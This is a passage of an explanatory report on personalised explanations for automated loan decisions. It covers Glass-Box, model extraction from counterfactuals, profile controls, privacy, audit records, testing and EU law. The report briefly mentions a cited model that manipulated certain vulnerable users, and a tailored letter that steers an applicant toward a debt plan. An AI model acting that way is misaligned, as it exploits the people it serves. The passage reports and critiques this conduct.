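- "Why given?" returns one that does change the features the user names.
- "What if?" returns the decision for a change that the user proposes.

If the user repeats a "why" question, Glass-Box gives the next explanation, and it tells the user when none are left. The user can also ask whether the decision is fair. Glass-Box then looks for a counterfactual that changes a protected characteristic, such as age or gender. The designers have to mark these characteristics in advance. Such a system makes it harder to keep explanations selective. A bank could still mention debt first, but Ruth would learn about waiting if she kept asking.

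There is little evidence that people benefit. Sokol and Flach collected informal feedback on Glass-Box from six AI experts at a conference and 11 visitors to a research festival, all of whom had shown an interest in the device. Many felt that the personalised answers gave them the information they wanted, which the default explanation had not. Some worried that they could not argue with the system or convince it that their case was more complicated. The researchers did not test understanding or compare Glass-Box with a system that adapts by itself.

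Letting people question the system freely can also expose the model. Glass-Box takes its counterfactuals directly from the decision tree, so an explanation like "had you been older than 25" reveals that the tree splits applicants at age 25. Sokol and Flach point out that someone who asks enough questions can reconstruct the tree, and then copy or game it.

Ruth's bank reveals even more. Her three options, €400 more income, €200 less in debt payments or eight more months, all close the same gap, so one month is equivalent to €50 more income or €25 less in debt payments. If she counts a month as one point, each €100 of income adds two points and each €100 of debt payments subtracts four. Her own figures then total 37 points, and she needs 45. If she guesses that the model adds up points, she can work out the whole formula from one letter, except for the cap of 24 months.

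Sokol and Flach suggest limiting the number of questions from people the operator does not trust, adding random noise to the figures, or replacing figures with phrases such as "slightly older". Noise and vague phrases make the explanation less useful. If noise turned €200 into €100, Ruth would cut her monthly debt payments by too little and be refused again, with 41 points. The bank could instead round every figure up and say so. Telling Ruth to cut her payments by €300 would work and would hide the threshold, but she would cut €100 a month more than she needed to.

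The value of keeping a formula secret depends on what people could do with it. A bank loses little by revealing its formula if applicants use it to qualify by paying off debts. If applicants could qualify by inventing an income, the bank would do better to check incomes than to hide the threshold.

### Control over the profile

An operator that keeps profiles has to decide whether people can see, correct, reset or switch off their profiles. Each of these controls presents a different difficulty.

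Seeing a profile helps only if the person can understand it. Most people can't interpret a weight of 0.18 on "confirmation", and the tumour example from PREF-XAI showed that learned weights can predict a person's choices well without reflecting the reasons for them. The system could instead describe what it does and the evidence it is using: "We show similar applicants first because you opened them in nearly every file."

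Corrections are easy to make, but people can be wrong about themselves. The new officer who nods at everything might set her own level to "expert". A correction should therefore change only the form of her explanations, not the core or any comprehension checks.

A reset clears accumulated mistakes, such as a one-sided note about missed payments. It would also delete a request for large print, so the operator should store access needs separately. As a less drastic option, Sokol and Flach recommend letting people reverse any single action that affects how the system explains things. An officer who opened the importance chart by accident could then remove that one observation.

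When someone switches the profile off, the system needs a good default. The person may lose little at first, since participants in the Sudoku study preferred the smallest explanation to the learned one after ten questions. The operator loses data, which gives it a reason to make the switch hard to find or the default worse. An auditor can check whether the default has been made worse by comparing it with what new users receive.

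ChatGPT has a partial version of such controls. OpenAI says the Personalization menu lets users choose a base style and tone and adjust features such as warmth and emoji use. Inferences are harder to control than these visible settings because people may not know the system has made them.

When a wrong inference would matter, a system can ask. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about a user's goals and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. For example, a system could ask Ruth whether she wants to qualify or to contest the decision.

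### Privacy and inferred traits

A profile can reveal more than the person meant to tell. A request for large print suggests poor eyesight, slow reading may suggest a language difficulty, and Ruth's question about how long a missed payment counts suggests she is short of money. A bank can limit what the profile reveals by storing the preference without its presumed cause, such as "large print" with no mention of eyesight. It can also delete old observations and keep the profile away from the lending model and the marketing department. The last rule matters most in Ruth's case, because the manipulative letter depended on a profile that noted her worry about delays.

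The explanation can also expose other people's information. Sokol and Flach warn that a malicious user might extract sensitive data that was used to train a model. The three similar applicants shown to the officer are real customers whose files she is allowed to see. Ruth might recognise a neighbour if the bank showed her the same comparison. The bank could instead show her invented applicants whose outcomes it has checked against the model.

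Protecting privacy makes it harder to check for unequal treatment. If the bank records nothing about age, disability or first language, it can't easily tell whether one group gets worse explanations. It could ask a sample of volunteers for these details and keep their answers outside the system, or test the system with invented profiles.

### Different explanations for equal cases

People with the same finances may compare letters and find different explanations. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on contradictory explanations and reports that they can confuse people and lower their trust. Some people take differences between explanations of similar cases as proof that the model is unfair. The differences can come from a flaw or random steps in the explanation method, or from a model whose behaviour changes abruptly between similar cases. In an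 adaptive explanation system, they can also come from the profile, and the reader can't tell which cause is responsible.

The bank can help by stating in each letter that it adapts the wording but lists the same facts for everyone. Ruth and the teacher could then compare their letters. If only one lists eight months of on-time payments, they have found a fault without needing to understand the model.

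Identical letters don't guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose that 85% of native speakers and 55% of other applicants can name all three options after reading the standard letter. If a simpler version raises the second figure to 80%, adaptation has made the outcome more equal. Fieldwork by Meske and colleagues in German home care gives a practical reason for such versions, because staff there differ widely in qualifications and command of the language. The bank should therefore compare both what it sends each group and what each group understands.

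### A record of what each person was told

A system that rewrites its explanations leaves no stable record to inspect unless the operator keeps copies. Running the system again may not reproduce an earlier explanation, because the user's profile has changed and the explanation method may include a random step.

For Ruth's refusal, a useful record would contain:

1. the input data, the decision and the version of the lending model
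2. the exact text she received, with the date
3. the other explanations that were available, with their scores
4. the parts of her profile that affected the choice, as they stood that day
5. the rule or objective that picked the winner, and any instructions to a language model
6. the results of the checks for faithfulness and for the core.

From the third and fifth items, a reviewer could tell whether a bank mentions debt because most people can act on it or because it is selling a debt plan. The record should also include the officer's version. If she approved a refusal without seeing the missed payment, a reviewer needs to know that the system had left it out.

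Records also help assign responsibility. Meske and colleagues ask who should answer for a decision when an explanation was easy to understand but imperfect. A reviewer can use the record to tell whether the fault lay with the lending model, the text of the explanation, or an officer who ignored a correct warning.

The drawback is that a complete record is a second profile, often more revealing than the first. The bank could delete the record once Ruth can no longer contest the decision, show her the explanations she received and what influenced them, and give auditors the full records with codes in place of names.

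### Four tests

Bove and colleagues argue that developers should check an explanation's faithfulness before evaluating anything else about it, because this check doesn't require users and because other problems are hard to interpret until it is done. The four tests below assume the system has passed faithfulness checks.

**One test varies the profile and holds the decision fixed.** The tester freezes the decision in Ruth's file at 37 points. The tester writes two profiles that differ in one respect, such as whether the officer objects to counting missed payments, and has the system produce many explanations for each. She counts how often each element of the core is missing from each set of explanations. She also splits the explanations for a single profile into two batches and compares them to see how much variation is due to chance.

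Rare faults take many attempts to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing an omission that occurs 2% of the time, she needs about 150 explanations for that profile. She also has to test unusual profiles, since Williams and colleagues' model behaved badly only with the few users it could manipulate.

Researchers have used this method on other kinds of answer, but applying it to explanations of a fixed decision is still a proposal. *Who's Asking?* (2025) describes a test that combines factual questions with descriptions of different askers, because the correct answer to a simple factual question generally doesn't depend on who asks. Jain and colleagues, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues, varied the information a model had about a user when it gave advice or judged claims.

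To test the explanations, the bank takes old files with known outcomes, changes some recommendations to make them wrong, and tells officers beforehand that it has done so. It assigns the forms of explanation at random, then counts how often officers accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones.

Silva and colleagues tested people with planted errors in a driving simulator, and Swaroop and colleagues did so in a medical game. A bank could try the method in training sessions, but the results would probably be too favourable. If 30% of practice recommendations are wrong and only 5% of real ones are, officers will be more alert in practice than in their ordinary work.

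**Predicting the model's decisions.** After Ruth reads her letter, the bank asks her what the model would do in cases the letter doesn't mention. For example, would she get the loan if her income rose by €200 and her debt payments fell by €100? She would, with exactly 45 points, but to answer correctly she has to see that half of one change plus half of another is enough. A second question should be one that can't be answered from the letter, such as whether most refused applicants have low incomes. The bank also asks the same questions of people who saw no explanation, so that it can subtract the correct answers people could guess without one.

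Testing people on changed cases matters because they can often guess the original decision from the tone of an explanation. Xuan and colleagues asked people both questions that an explanation could settle and questions it couldn't, and Mayne and colleagues had language models predict other models' answers to changed cases. Using such questions routinely to check how a system's adaptations affect each group of readers remains a proposal.

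**To compare ratings with comprehension over time**, the bank randomly assigns officers to an adaptive version or one with frozen profiles. Every month it collects their ratings and gives them a short prediction test on new files. The results might be as follows.

| Version | Rating, month 1 | Rating, month 6 | Correct predictions, month 1 | Correct predictions, month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3.6 | 4.3 | 70% | 64% |
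| Frozen | 3.6 | 3.7 | 70% | 72% |

Compared with the frozen version, adaptation has raised ratings by 0.6 and lowered comprehension by eight percentage points. Without the frozen group, the bank would underestimate the loss of comprehension, because officers learn about the model just by using it. The higher ratings would be easier to trust if comprehension had risen too.

Researchers have tested parts of this design. Foschini and colleagues measured preferences at three points in time, and several studies measured ratings and comprehension once. Tracking ratings and comprehension for months in a working adaptive system has only been proposed. This is the slowest and most expensive of the four tests, but the only one that would detect a gradual change in what people reward.

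### What EU law requires

Several provisions of the EU's AI Act affect adaptive explanations, although no article is specifically about them. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The letter that steers Ruth to the debt plan might fall under the ban, but a court would have to decide whether €2,400 is significant harm. Her worry about delays is not a listed vulnerability, though her debts might count as part of her economic situation.

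When the Act was still a draft, Carli and colleagues argued that the law should assess persuasive explanations under Article 5, for their power to manipulate, as well as under Article 13, which deals with transparency. They did not want such explanations banned. In the final Act, Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess creditworthiness, to give organisations like the bank the information they need to interpret the output. It does not address applicants. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Neither article requires the bank to tell Ruth that it tailored her letter.

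Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the decision's main elements. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as credit until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the chapter that sets those duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so its practical effect before that date is debatable. This matters little for Ruth, because the consumer credit rules that apply from 20 November 2026 give her a separate right.

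The General Data Protection Regulation already applies. The EU Court of Justice's ruling of 27 February 2025 on the refused mobile contract in Austria (case C-203/22) also covers trade secrets. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must submit that part to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The bank therefore can't refuse to explain its thresholds just by calling them secret.

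The profile is personal data as well. Under the same regulation, Ruth can ask for a copy of it and have errors corrected. She can also object at any time to its use for direct marketing, and the bank must then stop using it to sell her the debt plan.
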